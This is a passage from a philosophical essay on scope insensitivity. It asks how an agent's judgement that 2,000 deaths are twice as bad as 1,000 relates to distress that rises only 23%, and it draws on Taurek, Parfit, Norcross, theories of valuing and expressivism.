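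However, it contradicts itself if it sometimes evaluates lives saved and sometimes deaths. The table applies the same curve to both, with higher values being better in the third column and lower distress being better in the fourth.

| Option, with 2,000 people in danger | Lives saved on average | Expected value, counting lives saved | Expected distress, counting deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 1,000 for certain | 1,000 | 7.94 | 7.94 |
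| 60% chance of saving all 2,000 | 1,200 | 5.87 | 3.91 |
| 20% chance of saving all 2,000 | 400 | 1.96 | 7.82 |

The agent ranks the certain rescue best of the three options when it counts lives saved and worst when it counts deaths. When counting deaths, it would even give up the certain rescue for a 20% chance of saving everyone, which saves 600 fewer people on average. Its curve makes it too cautious under one description and too reckless under the other, at least by the standard of its own judgement. A linear valuation avoids the conflict because saving 1,000 more people always means 1,000 fewer deaths, although it can give great weight to tiny probabilities of vast outcomes.

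### Whether a consistent curve would help

The agent could reply that it will count only deaths, add them all up first and apply the curve to the total. Its preferences would then not be circular, because the curve assigns one number to each total and the preferences follow the order of those numbers. The agent would therefore avoid the problem Yudkowsky warns about, which is that people who try to violate utilitarianism run into circular preferences. Such preferences leave them open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look attractive but together cost them money and gain them nothing.

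The same is true when there is risk. The standard axioms of expected utility theory require a person's preferences between gambles to be consistent, but they do not require value to grow in proportion to the amount of money or the number of deaths. Most people would rather have a million dollars for certain than an even chance of two million, and that is not irrational. An agent that minimised the expected square root of the number of deaths would also satisfy the axioms.

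But the total has to include *all* deaths, and about 60 million people die every year. The square root of 60 million is about 7,746. Another 1,000 deaths would raise it by 0.06455, and another 2,000 would raise it by 0.12910. So even on a square-root valuation, 2,000 extra deaths are about 1.99999 times as bad as 1,000. An exponent of 0.3 gives the same ratio to five decimal places. The ratio stays so close to 2 because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, and a few thousand deaths are a tiny fraction of 60 million.

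*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), which is about theories of what makes one outcome better than another, gives a more general version of this result. Several kinds of theory that do not simply add up value, including average utilitarianism, come to agree with theories that do as the population unaffected by a decision grows. The paper also argues that real unaffected populations are large enough for this to matter in practice.

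The curve would still matter for a catastrophe about as large as the background death toll. By the square-root valuation, 120 million extra deaths would be only 1.77 times as bad as 60 million. Some other curves level off so fast that the ratio stays well below two whatever the background. But after 60 million deaths, these curves would be so close to their ceiling that the agent would pay almost nothing to prevent another thousand. The shoppers in the bird survey were not following such a curve, since vast numbers of birds die every year and the first 2,000 still mattered to them.

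So an agent whose concern rises by only 23% when a disaster is twice as deadly cannot be valuing the state of the world in any of these ways. It starts counting from zero with each disaster, as if nobody had died in any other. That would make sense if it were valuing something about itself, such as how it feels or how much good it has done. A listener can reasonably care less about hearing a song for the hundredth time, because boredom has changed the experience, but earlier deaths in a flood don't make dying any less bad for the hundredth victim.

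*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the common desire to do good oneself from true benevolence, which it describes as a desire that the world be better. The two can lead to different choices when people want to make a difference but dislike risk. Together, people with such preferences can leave the world worse than if they had chosen differently. This is probably the case when one hundred agents each save 1,000 people for certain instead of taking the 60% gamble.

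Greaves and colleagues also show that these preferences can violate *stochastic dominance*. An agent with them may reject an option that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some. For example, suppose a storm has an even chance of killing 1,000 people or nobody. Diverting it would save the 1,000 if it was going to kill them, but would kill 999 other people if it was going to kill nobody. This replaces an even chance of 1,000 deaths with an even chance of 999, which is an improvement. But the agent would either prevent 1,000 deaths or cause 999, and an agent averse enough to risk in the difference it makes will leave the storm alone.

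One way to repair such preferences, proposed in *Better difference-making views*, is to sort each option's possible outcomes from best to worst before comparing them. The agent would compare best case with best case (no deaths either way) and worst with worst (999 deaths against 1,000), and would see that diverting the storm can only help. An agent could therefore care about making a difference without making this mistake. But it would still be caring about its own contribution, whereas its judgement was about how bad the deaths are.

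### Taurek's coin

A more radical objection is that the number of deaths does not matter at all. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. If all six were strangers, Taurek would flip a coin to give each of them an equal chance of surviving, and would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

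Taurek's reason is that a death matters because of what it means to the person who dies. If the five die, each of them loses as much as David would have lost, but nobody loses five times as much. Taurek thinks that anyone who calls the five deaths worse has to say for whom, since they are worse for the five but David's death is worse for David. He would save five valuable objects from a fire and leave one, because the five together are worth more to him, but he refuses to think about people in that way.

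Taurek also argues that if the drug belonged to David, he could use it to save his own life without wronging the five. He thinks that what is permissible for David must be permissible for a third party too, unless the third party has some special obligation. Parfit (1978) replies in *Innumerate Ethics* that people may give priority to their *own* lives, which a third party who saved David would not be doing.

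Parfit also defends adding up losses. Someone might decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for them than one migraine, because they would suffer more in total. This is easy to understand, and it doesn't imply that fifty headaches feel like a migraine. If fifty people each had one headache about as bad as these, the total suffering would be about the same. Taurek is right that no single person would experience that total, but one total can be larger than another without anyone experiencing it.

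This shows that a sum of losses makes sense, but not that it matters morally. Parfit relies on equality to argue that it does. Taurek thinks we express equal concern for people by giving everyone the same chance, while Parfit thinks equal concern leads to saving the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Both are recognisable ways of treating people as equals, so an appeal to equality alone will not persuade someone inclined to toss a coin.

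*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, tries to justify saving the larger group without directly counting its members. If that works, a person could have a duty to save 2,000 people instead of 1,000 even if 2,000 deaths are not twice as bad as 1,000.

Walden (2020), in *Incomparable Numbers*, thinks the mistake comes before the addition, when we say that two people have *equal* value. On Walden's account, comparing the value of two things commits us to being willing to exchange them on some terms. This makes no sense within a friendship or a marriage, because it would be a different relationship with someone else in the other person's place. Walden argues that sound moral reasoning cannot rely on comparisons of people's value either. Walden does not base this on Taurek's appeal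 to empathy. Empathy has to be corrected from an impartial point of view before it can count as moral judgement, and adding up may seem appropriate from that point of view.

If Taurek or Walden is right, the agent should give up its judgement that 2N deaths are twice as bad as N. But neither view would justify its distress. An agent that agreed with Taurek would have no more reason to save 2,000 strangers than to save a different 1,000, so it could not defend feeling 23% worse about the larger group. Both views are also weaker when the larger disaster would kill the same 1,000 people and another 1,000. The larger disaster is then worse for the second thousand and better for nobody, so the agent can call it worse without weighing anyone's death against anyone else's. It would still need another reason to call it twice as bad.

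### Deaths and headaches

Many people who would save five lives over one are reluctant to add up small harms. In Mann's (2026) examples, it seems right to treat a million people's broken fingers before one person's broken arm, but wrong to treat a million people's mild headaches before saving one person's life. The Relevance View tries to accommodate both reactions by letting weaker claims add up only if each is close enough in strength to the competing stronger claim.

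Voorhoeve (2014) defends a principle of this kind in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, and *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out step by step. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to be helped, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. Under the principle, we should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

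If one rescue would save 2,000 strangers from death and another would save 1,000, and the strangers are otherwise alike, then all 3,000 claims are equally strong and therefore relevant. The larger group's claims add up to twice the smaller group's. So this principle treats equal deaths exactly as a linear valuation does, even though it limits when claims can be added.

The principle has trouble with sequences of choices. In *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021), Wu reports that Joe Horton objected to views like this because of their verdicts in cases with risk and several decisions. Wu shows that the same problem arises without risk, and blames the principles about choice over time that the objection relies on. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* also defends limited aggregation, but concedes that Horton's argument rules out some versions of it.

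The more extreme view is that *no* number of tiny harms can outweigh a terrible one. A well-known test of this view is whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for a googolplex of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. (A googolplex is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros.) Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse. Most of the argument about such cases concerns whether a chain of smaller comparisons can lead from the tiny harms to the terrible one.

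In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) builds a chain of comparisons in which some number of mutilations is worse than one death, some number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If each step is correct and "worse than" is transitive (if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C), then some finite number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

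Someone could avoid this conclusion by denying one of the steps, but they would then have to say that some harm is worse than any number of slightly less serious harms. If that harm were death, one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds incredible. They could instead deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross imagines a driver who must choose between causing one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the legs, and the death worse than the headaches, then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

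*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) explains Parfit's argument that always preferring one large benefit to many small ones can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that for each person in a population of a million and one, we can either give that person an extra year of life or give everyone else an extra minute. Choosing the year every time gives everyone one extra year, while choosing the minutes every time gives everyone a million extra minutes, or about 1.9 years. The argument is strong when the choices repeat and the benefits spread evenly, but its implications are less clear for a single choice in which one person dies and is not compensated.

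In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit suggests that people who favour the one over the many may really want to help whoever would be worst off. Most of us would not save one person with arthritis from blindness if we could instead save any number of blind people from arthritis. Blindness is a much greater harm than arthritis, but the one person would end up no worse off than each of the others. Parfit also points out that someone facing a greater harm could have a more urgent claim to our help, even if many smaller harms made a worse outcome. On that view, someone could save the one person and still agree that harms add up.

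Norcross's last argument is that we already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives, but few people think it is wrong not to have one. However, most drivers who enjoy the convenience also accept the risk. Norcross replies that some victims are children, and that others die from the extra pollution without going near a road. This answers the objection that the victims consented, but the shared risk still makes speed limits rather unlike killing one person to cure other people's headaches.

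Critics often charge that the extreme view is itself a product of scope insensitivity. Nobody can imagine a googolplex of people, so thinking about their discomfort feels much like thinking about a crowd's. Norcross makes a similar point about choosing between two years of torture and a hangnail that lasts throughout a life of 32 million years. Two years of such a life is the same share as 2.6 minutes of an 80-year life, and we have little reason to trust our reactions to either the torture or the hangnail on that scale.

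In *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* (2022), Vinding answers that we are also bad at imagining intensity. People who have never been tortured may underestimate torture at least as badly as they underestimate large numbers. The experiments on scope insensitivity compare different amounts of the same kind of harm, such as one sick child with eight, so they do not show that people misjudge a trade-off between agony and mild discomfort. Vinding thinks that agony and mild discomfort may be bad in different ways, so that no amount of discomfort is as bad as agony.

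This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it does not answer Norcross's chain, in which no one has to compare the two ends directly. Yudkowsky also objects that if harms were put on separate tiers, the lower tier would never affect a decision, because there would always be some tiny chance of affecting the higher one. (He credits Peter Norvig with the point that if Isaac Asimov's fictional robots gave absolute priority to not harming humans, their behaviour would show no sign of their other laws.) Vinding accepts something close to this. In practice, a vast number of people who seem to be in mild discomfort probably includes some in agony, so a large enough number could outweigh one apparent case of agony.

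These arguments affect how the agent should weigh deaths against headaches, but not how it should compare different numbers of deaths. It could believe that no number of headaches is as bad as one death and still judge that 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000. Vinding's reply would not excuse the agent's distress either, because it concerns harms of different kinds, and deaths are all the same kind of harm.

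## Whether valuing something is the same as judging it valuable

The agent has good reasons for judging that 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000. Some philosophers think that to value something is simply to judge it good, so the agent already values 2,000 lives twice as much as 1,000, whatever it feels. If they are right, the agent's valuation is already linear and needs no revision, and only its feelings are out of proportion to the number of deaths.

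### Valuing as thinking good

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, defended this view while trying to explain how people can act intentionally but unfreely, as addicts may do. He argued that they want one thing and value another. On his account, to value a state of affairs is to think it good, but people can desire things without thinking them good at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value in the injury.

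Someone may also value what they desire but desire it more or less strongly than they think it deserves, which is close to the agent's situation. Watson distinguishes a person's *valuational system*, the considerations that lead them to judge what they should do, from their *motivational system*, the considerations that move them to act. The agent's judgement that 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000 belongs to its valuational system. Its distress belongs with hunger and anger, which arise and persist whatever a person judges to be good. In decision theory terms, the agent's judgement, not its distress, sets the value of each outcome, which the agent then multiplies by the outcome's probability.

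Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that they would put forward in a cool moment, without deceiving themselves, so not every sincere remark about value counts as a judgement of this kind. His account excludes opinions that a strong desire produces and that vanish with it. It also excludes some attitudes that come from upbringing. Someone may say that divorce is wicked, and feel guilty at the thought of it, while seeing no justification for staying married. "Every life counts equally" could likewise be a phrase that people learn as children and repeat without relying on it. An agent that can calmly defend its linear judgement is less open to this suspicion.

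Watson also thinks that nobody can value something without ever being inclined to pursue it. An agent that would pay 23% more to prevent twice as many deaths is responding to the number, so it passes this easy test. Watson says that values must have a considerable grip on a person's motives, but not how closely motives must follow a judgement about ratios.

Watson later abandoned the view that valuing something is the same as judging it good. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) quotes Watson's 1987 admission that the earlier work had conflated the two, and that judging something good is not always connected with motivation.

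### Emotions as judgements

Watson's early view leaves the agent's distress out of its valuing. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum defended a theory that includes it by treating emotions as judgements. On this theory, to be angry with someone is to judge that they have done wrong, and to grieve is to judge that something of great importance is gone. If this theory is right and valuing is judging, the identity view covers feelings as well as considered opinions. A conflict between the agent's distress and its stated view about deaths would then be an ordinary inconsistency, like believing two different dates for the same battle. The agent would resolve it by working out which belief was false.

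However, the distress clashes with the agent's judgement only if it includes a judgement about *how* bad the deaths are. Nussbaum connects the intensity of an emotion with the importance that the person gives to its object. The agent's distress might then amount to a judgement that 2,000 deaths are 23% more important than 1,000. But she means importance to the person's own goals and attachments. A distant flood that kills twice as many strangers could be 23% more important to the agent in this sense and still be twice as bad. Those two judgements are about different things, so consistency gives the agent no reason to change either. This reply is harder to use if the agent's own goals include preventing as many deaths as possible.

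### Desires, reasons and emotional vulnerability

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) treats valuing as a kind of desire. To value something is "just desiring to desire" it (quoted in Jahn and Beck 2023, *Do you believe in Deep Down?*). A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes the craving would go away desires to smoke but does not value smoking. Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and also has a separate proof against treating desires as beliefs about what is good.

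This theory fits the agent's predicament well, since the agent wants to care twice as much about 2,000 deaths as about 1,000 but does not. However, a desire to desire something involves both how much the agent wants to have the concern and how strong it wants the concern to be. To match the judgement, the agent must want a concern that is twice as strong for 2,000 deaths, though it may want this only mildly.

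Watson's objection to Harry Frankfurt also applies here. On Frankfurt's theory, which *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) calls the most influential of its kind, a desire is a person's own if they want it to lead them all the way to action and have no higher-order aversion to wanting this. Watson replied that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, so adding it to a conflict only adds another competing desire. The agent may want to care more about large disasters and may also wish it did not want this, because caring is exhausting, and it cannot decide which desire to follow by counting levels of desire.

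Michael Smith took the opposite side in *Valuing: Desiring or Believing?* (1992). According to Jahn and Beck, Smith holds that valuing something is believing it valuable, which means believing that we have a normative reason, a consideration that really counts in favour of acting in some way. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, discusses why this is puzzling. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, but they also seem to motivate people, as desires usually do. Dispositional theories try to solve the puzzle by treating the judgement as a belief about what we would desire under certain conditions. The agent could believe that in better conditions it would want to prevent 2,000 deaths twice as much as 1,000, while at present it wants to only 23% more. Its valuing would then be linear, though its desires would fall short of it. Any such theory must explain what it is to believe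 something valuable, and Kubala notes Lewis's warning that the explanation can easily become circular.

Samuel Scheffler thinks that valuing takes more than a belief or a desire. According to Kubala, Scheffler's account has four requirements for valuing something for its own sake:

- a belief that it is good, valuable or worthy;
- a susceptibility to various emotions about it;
- a disposition to experience those emotions as appropriate;
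- a disposition to treat some considerations about it as reasons for action.

The agent meets all of Scheffler's requirements for valuing the lives of strangers. It believes that their lives are valuable, their deaths distress it, it thinks some distress is appropriate, and it treats the deaths as reasons to act. This does not settle *how much* it values their lives. When the number of deaths doubles, the agent believes the outcome is twice as bad, but its distress rises by 23%. The weight it gives the deaths as reasons could rise by either amount or by something in between. Scheffler's requirements do not include a rule for combining these figures, so there may be no single amount by which the agent's valuing increases. There is even less reason to expect one if, as Rossi et al. argue, valuing something is having a sentiment towards it and there are as many ways of valuing as there are types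 of sentiment.

### Valuing without judging, and judging without valuing

Valuing something differs from judging it valuable if people can do either without the other. Kubala borrows an example from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in which someone judges the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them or motivated to read them. Kubala thinks this need not be irrational, because people have limited time and emotional capacity but can in principle judge any number of things valuable. This explanation fits responses to deaths well. Judging that a million deaths are a thousand times as bad as a thousand takes an agent no more effort than judging that two are twice as bad as one, but the agent can feel only so much distress.

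Kubala's main argument concerns the reverse case, in which someone values a thing without believing it valuable. Rafael thinks that following professional sport is a waste of time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, and begins to watch matches in pubs, learn about the German players and discuss them with friends. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and he thinks his frustration is appropriate. But when asked whether football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. He meets all of Scheffler's requirements for valuing football except the belief that it is valuable, and Kubala concludes that he values it anyway, as people may do with trashy television shows.

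A defender of the identity view could say that Rafael really values the tournament's atmosphere, or that he has an unspoken belief that football is valuable. Kubala replies that Rafael's emotions are about the matches, and that the only evidence for an unspoken belief would be those emotions and his new habits. This is a good reply to anyone who adds the belief just to save the theory. The case also suggests why the agent might not notice a mismatch. When it reads about 2,000 deaths, its distress may seem appropriate until it remembers how it felt about 1,000.

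In many real cases, people have some of the dispositions that valuing involves and lack others. Jahn and Beck imagine Barak, who used to work hard to resolve tensions with his partner Abby, respond to the ups and downs in Abby's life and give Abby's needs special weight. He gradually becomes severely depressed and does almost none of this, though he still sincerely says that he values the relationship. On a *surface-account*, valuing consists entirely of dispositions to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways, so Barak no longer values the relationship. On a *layer-account*, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the relationship as valuable and normally causes those dispositions. On this view, Barak's sincere statement is evidence that he still has the underlying state.

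The surface-account gives no clear answer about the period when Barak had lost only some of these dispositions. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses similar cases of belief, such as a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but tends to act otherwise. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that this person has the belief or that they lack it. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* extends the approach to valuing. On this view, to value one's marriage is to live in a certain way, and being disposed to say that one values it is only a small part of that.

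By this standard, the agent only partly values 2,000 lives twice as much as 1,000. The agent says they are worth twice as much and can argue for it, but doesn't feel it and may not act on it. On a layer-account, the agent could have the linear valuation in full. It could also have two conflicting representations, one that guides its deliberate statements and another that guides its distress. Some philosophers explain conflicting beliefs this way.

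Jahn and Beck do not choose between the accounts. They think the choice depends partly on what we want to use the concept of valuing for. A layer-account may explain behaviour more deeply, while a surface-account encourages people to examine how they actually live. The surface-account seems more useful to an agent deciding whether it needs to change, because under that account the agent cannot credit itself with a linear valuation just for asserting one. Once the agent has decided to change, a layer-account may be more useful, because it directs attention to the causes of the agent's feelings and choices.

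*Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012) argues that there is no sharp line between these attitudes, and that only "an unusual psychological wedge" will separate believing something good from desiring it. Large numbers may have this effect. Almost everyone who believes that a death is bad also wants to prevent it, but as the number of deaths grows, how bad people believe the deaths are and how strongly they want to prevent them can increase at very different rates.

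### Fear of flying and distress of the wrong size

*Recalcitrant emotions*, which persist although the person judges them to be mistaken, are the standard difficulty for the theory that emotions are judgements. Someone may judge that flying is safe and still be afraid when the plane takes off. If their fear is a judgement that flying is dangerous, they believe both that it is dangerous and that it is not. People do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, but nervous flyers do not seem confused in this way, since they could recite the safety statistics throughout the flight.

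One alternative is to compare emotions with perceptions. Milona (2021) defends perceptualism, the view that emotional experiences essentially involve felt representations of value that are not beliefs. *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?*, by Kurth, Crosby and Basse, critically reviews Christine Tappolet's version, on which to be disgusted by maggot-infested meat is to perceive it as disgusting. Fear of flying would then resemble a visual illusion in which two lines look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. A common objection is that a fear someone knows to be groundless seems slightly irrational, while seeing an illusion is not irrational at all.

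Like fear of flying, the agent's distress stays the same however firmly the agent holds to its judgement. But unlike fear on a safe flight, distress is the right emotion to feel about 2,000 deaths, so any mistake would be in how strong it is.

The argument from contradictory beliefs, which is directed against the theory that emotions are judgements, is weaker for scope insensitivity than for fear of flying. Someone can fear a single flight while judging it safe. But the agent's distress at 2,000 deaths represents them as terrible, and the agent agrees. A conflict appears only when the agent compares this distress with its distress at 1,000 deaths, and only if the ratio between the two feelings represents a ratio of badness. If the feelings represent only which disaster is worse, they are accurate, because the larger disaster always causes more distress.

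Perceptualists could say that the agent has a compressed scale and is not under an illusion. Perceived brightness is compressed in the same way, but people can still use their eyes to tell which lamp is brighter. A compressed scale can even preserve the exact quantity. If the agent knows that its distress is $D = N^{0.3}$, it can work backwards to the number of deaths:

$$N = D^{1/0.3} \approx D^{3.33}.$$

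The agent can estimate the number of deaths from its distress, since 9.78 units corresponds to 2,000 deaths. This method magnifies errors, so misjudging the distress by 5% would put the estimate out by about 18%. Nervous flyers, however, cannot work out from their fear that the plane is safe. The comparison with an illusion is fairer for an agent with the bounded curve, because that agent might not be able to tell its distress at 2,000 deaths from its distress at a million.

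The corrected emotion is also harder to specify here than for nervous flyers, who have a reason to want their fear to disappear if they accept that flying is safe. If the agent's judgement requires anything of its distress, it may require only that its distress at 2,000 deaths be double its distress at 1,000. The agent could achieve this by raising its distress at 2,000 deaths to 15.9 units, or by caring less and reducing its distress at 1,000 to 4.9.

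Scope insensitivity resembles fear of flying in that a sincere judgement fails to control an emotion. Anyone who thinks the judgement and the emotion are a single state has to explain how that can happen.

### Whether feelings misreport how much people care

Nate Soares's essay *On caring* argues that people should not trust their feelings to show how much they care. Soares compares these feelings to a "care-o-meter" that works for about 150 people but cannot go high enough for billions. In the essay's main example, a student called Daniel decides that he would give three minutes or $3 to save one oiled bird. He doesn't expect his feelings to reflect how much he cares about large numbers of birds, so he multiplies that value by the number of birds. He concludes that he actually cares enough about the birds in a recent oil spill to value saving them at $50,000 or more, which would be $3 each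 for about 16,700 birds.

One commenter replied that Daniel's brain had correctly shown how much he cared, and that calling this a misreport was like calling a thermometer broken because it showed an unwelcome fever. In the commenter's view, Daniel simply thought he should care more.

Multiplying a feeling cannot settle this dispute. In a parody from the same discussion, Daniel multiplies his joy at finding $20 by a million and robs a bank. The calculation is absurd because few people think every further $20 matters as much as the first. Multiplying makes sense for birds only if each bird matters equally, which is the judgement that Daniel's feelings fail to match. The $50,000 therefore follows from that judgement and the $3 he would pay for one bird, and is not an independent measurement of how much he cares.

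His later choices are better evidence. Soares's Daniel does not give $50,000 to the birds, because he comes to think other problems are even more important. If he then devotes a lot of time and money to those problems, his choices agree with his judgement, and we can reasonably say that his feelings understated his concern. If he carries on as before, only his words support the higher figure, and the commenter's description is more accurate.

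Soares could reply that people do have a proportional concern, but the limits of human feeling hide it. Jahn and Beck consider a similar suggestion about Barak. If a drug cured his depression and his old dispositions returned, it might seem that he had them all along and that the depression had masked them. For deaths, the nearest equivalent to the drug may be the switch to deaths per day, which made perceived war tolls almost linear in the study that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe. But perceiving the size of a toll is different from feeling distress about it, so this is only weak evidence that people would feel proportional distress if nothing masked it.

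The disagreement is partly about what "caring" means. *On 'On Caring'*, a friendly reply to Soares, admits it has no crisp definition of the word. Soares's claim that feelings are an inaccurate guide to how much we care is plausible if caring is what someone would stand by after reflection, but hard to make sense of if caring is itself a feeling.

The choice of words can still affect what people do. Other commenters discussed someone who says that other people matter as much as they do, but who keeps most of their own money. This person might not value others equally, though they ought to, or might value others equally but not act on it. One commenter thought that both descriptions called for the same actions but might need different remedies. The person would need to change their valuation in the first case and have more willpower in the second.

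### What there would be to revise

The theories give different meanings to the instruction "revise the valuation to match the judgement".

| Theory | What the instruction would mean for the agent |
|---|---|
| Valuing is judging good, or believing that we have reasons | Its valuing already matches. It can only bring its feelings and choices under the control of its judgement. |
| Emotions are judgements | It should work out whether its distress and its stated view are about the same thing. If they are, it should give up the false one. |
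| Valuing is desiring to desire | If it wants its concern to double, its valuing already matches and its concern has to catch up. Otherwise it has to acquire that want. |
| Valuing combines belief, emotion and reasons (Scheffler) | It should change its emotions and the weight it gives to deaths as reasons, until both fit its belief. |
| Emotions are perceptions of value | It could try to recalibrate its distress, or leave it alone and correct for it. |
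| Surface-account | It should change how it feels, chooses and deliberates in general. A single proportional donation would not be enough. |
| Layer-account | It should find the underlying state that represents the deaths and change it if it is not linear. If it already is, the agent should find out what stops it from affecting feelings and choices. |

Even if the agent's judgement counts as a valuation, the agent still has a problem, because its distress and its choices can diverge from that judgement. Watson would count a divergence in its choices as a limit on its freedom. The identity view makes it harder, though, for the agent to treat its distress as a rival opinion about how bad the deaths are. Scheffler's account and the surface-account give the distress a bigger role, because they make emotional responses part of valuing.

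If the distress is part of valuing, the agent needs some way to influence it. *Value and the regulation of the sentiments* distinguishes short bouts of emotion from lasting attitudes, and examines whether people can regulate the bouts in the way that treating something as a value requires. The agent's distress at a news report is one such bout. The agent may be unable to double the distress on demand, even if it can gradually change the attitude behind it.

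Most of these proposals also assume that the agent's judgement is a belief, or at least something separate from its feelings. Expressivists, who think that a moral judgement expresses an attitude such as disapproval, would first ask what attitude someone expresses by calling one disaster "twice as bad" as another.

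## Whether a moral judgement expresses a felt attitude

If expressivists are right, the agent's judgement about 2,000 deaths only expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact. But if that attitude is distress, it is only 23% stronger than the agent's distress about 1,000 deaths, so the agent seems to express an attitude it lacks when it calls the larger disaster "twice as bad". David Hume, whom many expressivists consider a forerunner, faced a similar difficulty in 1740 about distance rather than number.

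### Correcting the feeling or correcting the language

Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, traces moral approval to sympathy. We approve of a generous character because we share in the pleasure it gives other people. An obvious objection is that we sympathise more with our compatriots than with foreigners, yet approve equally of the same virtues in England and in China.

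Hume replied that people would constantly contradict each other if everyone judged from their own position, so they learn to judge from "steady and general points of view". A diligent servant may inspire more affection than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but we don't call the servant more praiseworthy, because we know that Brutus would inspire more admiration if we were equally close to him. Hume admitted, however, that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, "or at least" to correct our language when we can't change the sentiments, and that few people heartily love what is far away and does them no good.

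It is hard to say whether the corrected judgement is still a sentiment. Hume describes the reason that opposes our passions as "nothing but a general calm determination of the passions", which suggests that the corrected judgement is a quieter feeling. But he also says that blaming an ancient crime as much as a recent one nearby means knowing that the ancient crime would provoke equally strong disapproval if it were equally close. That is a belief *about* a feeling, and people who correct only their language could hold it while feeling almost nothing.

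This helps to explain how the agent can judge one thing and feel another, but the correction for distance does not work for number. Moving closer to two floods would make both more distressing. If it multiplied the agent's distress by ten, 2,000 deaths would still cause only 23% more distress than 1,000 (98 units rather than 79). The agent needs a different standpoint, such as imagining that it learns of each death separately and responds afresh each time. Its distress would then be exactly twice as great for 2,000 deaths as for 1,000. Nobody could do this, but the correction for distance can also require an impossible standpoint, such as being close to Brutus.

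It is less clear why the agent should judge from that standpoint. Hume wanted a general point of view to avoid contradictions, but the agent could avoid contradictions by always responding to the total number of deaths. Its standard would then be stable but not linear, since the ratio would still be 1.23.

### Exclamation marks, influence and plans

Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) defends a stark form of expressivism. Ayer argued that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the other person stole it, and that the word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. On this view, the general judgement that stealing money is wrong cannot be true or false. It is like writing "Stealing money!!", where the shape and thickness of the exclamation marks show what kind of disapproval the writer feels.

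Ayer distinguished expressing a feeling from reporting it. People can report boredom by saying that they are bored, or express it through their tone and gestures while talking about something else. On this view, an agent that calls 2,000 deaths twice as bad as 1,000 is expressing a feeling rather than reporting one, so it is not making a false report about its distress. But it might still be expressing more distress than it feels, like someone who fakes a yawn. In Ayer's notation, which uses exclamation marks to express feeling, it would be doubling their thickness for a feeling that was only 23% stronger.

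Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), tied moral words less closely to the speaker's present feelings. He thought that people use moral judgements mainly to influence attitudes, and offered "I do like this; do so as well" as a rough paraphrase of "This is good". A word's emotive meaning is its tendency, developed through its history of use, to produce feelings or result from them. The phrase "old maid" sounds contemptuous even when the speaker feels no contempt. Similarly, "twice as bad" could keep its usual meaning when the speaker lacks the usual feeling.

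Stevenson also imagined a mother who tells her children that they all like to be neat. She says this to make it true, and would not bother if she already believed it. Similarly, the agent might call 2,000 deaths twice as bad so that its listeners, or even the agent itself, will eventually feel that they are. The judgement would then be an attempt to revise values, but this would not explain why the agent wants to double the concern rather than triple it.

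Later expressivists tied moral judgements less closely to momentary feelings. Simon Blackburn identifies moral judgements with stable concerns, and has tried to show that expressivists can legitimately speak of moral truth and moral facts. Allan Gibbard argued in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that to call an action wrong is to accept norms on which guilt and resentment about it make sense. He later held, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) explain in *Metaethical Implications*, that to judge that one ought, all things considered, to do something is to plan to do it. Concerns, norms and plans can all outlast a feeling, so any of them might explain why the agent keeps its judgement when its distress falls short of it.

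Expressivists had good reason to make this move. It is very odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", but not at all odd to say "Two thousand deaths are twice as bad as one thousand, but I don't feel twice as bad about them." *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox* argues against expressivism from comparisons of this kind, between the way ordinary assertions are connected with belief and the way moral assertions are supposed to be connected with attitudes. A Pomona College course page, *Ethical Theory Spring 2022*, gives the simpler example that people can say "that was wrong" while feeling nothing much, without misusing the language.

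Another difficulty, known as the Frege–Geach problem, concerns moral words inside longer sentences. Someone who has not decided whether 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000 can still say that *if* they are, governments should spend twice as much to prevent them, and saying so expresses no attitude to the deaths. Denials raise a similar problem. The agent thinks that the larger disaster is twice as bad, a follower of Taurek thinks that it is not, and a third person has never considered the matter. All three might feel the same distress, so distress cannot distinguish their opinions.

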